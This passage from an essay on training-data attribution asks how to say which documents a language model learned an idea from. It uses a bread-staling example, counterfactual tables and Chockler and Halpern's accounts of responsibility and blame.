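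How much the original matters in this sense depends on how many of the other documents descend from it. The table uses the hundred bread documents with diminishing returns, and assumes that without the original column, its descendants would be missing and everything else would be the same.

| Documents descended from the column, including the column itself | Fall in v if a developer deletes the column | Fall in v if nobody had written it |
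|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.994 |
| 90 | 0.0003 | 0.593 |
| 50 | 0.0003 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |

If every document descends from the column, the column has a strong claim to be the single source. But if half the authors discovered the fact independently, the model would have learned it almost as well without the column. Fourteen independent documents are enough to keep v above one half, however many copies the column has. This is true even though the column came first, because a baker who noticed the effect himself would have written about it without the column.

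The figures in the table's last column are probably too high. Some of the people who copied the newspaper column might otherwise have copied the baker or made the discovery themselves, and a newspaper with an empty space would have printed something else about food. To know what would have happened without the column, one would need to know how easy the idea is to discover and how else people would have come across it. A developer could delete the column and all its known descendants and train a new model, but this would only test the assumption in the table, and wouldn't show what people would have written instead. Even that experiment would require reliable records of who copied whom.

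Originals and copies differ from independent documents in how they are connected, and the difference is important. *Overdetermination and causal connections* (2025) argues that the connections among several causes are what matter in deciding whether a plausible theory can allow widespread overdetermination. A column and its copies are connected through the person who wrote the column. Independent authors who write that bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator are connected mainly through bread itself, which does go stale faster there. Tracing their agreement to its common origin would lead to a fact about starch rather than to an author or document.

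The first-author reply also needs a rule for where to stop tracing the idea back. The columnist may have learned the fact from a cookery book, whose author learned it from a chemist. The earliest statement may not be in the training data at all, in which case the model learned the idea from documents that descend from a source it never read. We can reasonably call that source the origin of the idea, but this explains how the idea reached the corpus, while training-data attribution concerns how it got from the corpus into the model.

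For an invented fact like those in FakeWiki, the two explanations can identify the same article as the source, because every document that taught the fact derives from it. The reply therefore gives a unique answer when the relevant documents share one ancestor, nobody would have written another in its place, and the person asking cares about the documents' history.

### Letting the asker's purpose decide

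People usually have a reason for asking where an idea came from, and that reason may determine the unit, the counterfactual and whether credit must be divided. An author who wants her work removed from a model has already chosen the unit (everything she wrote) and the counterfactual (a model trained without it), and she does not need a rule for dividing credit. A developer who wants the model to lose a false belief needs a set of training data, preferably small, whose removal would eliminate the belief. Somebody who wants to divide a payment needs shares that add up to the total.

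This is the most useful of the replies, but anyone who gives it accepts the argument's conclusion that the question alone has no unique answer. They supply the missing choices from outside the question. Two people who ask the same question for different purposes can get different answers, and both answers can be correct.

It also assumes that a purpose is specific enough to settle every choice, and many purposes are not. For example, the aim of paying suppliers fairly does not determine whether a hundred independent authors should count as one supplier or a hundred. That aim may even include conflicting goals, since no rule that ignores who owns each document can always both pay out the full amount and remain robust to copying.

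In law, who must pay for damage can depend on a convention. Chockler and Halpern consider two people whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, either of which would have been enough to break it. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from one of them if the other has no money, even though each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which might suggest a payment of $50 each. The doctrine determines who must pay because courts and legislators adopted it, and they could have adopted another.

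Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected, before acting, to have for the outcome. In another of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Blaming a publisher for a model's false belief would therefore require knowing what the publisher could have foreseen, as well as how its articles affected the model.

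A person who is just curious about where a model's idea came from may have no purpose that settles these choices. She could pick a purpose, but another curious person could reasonably pick a different one.
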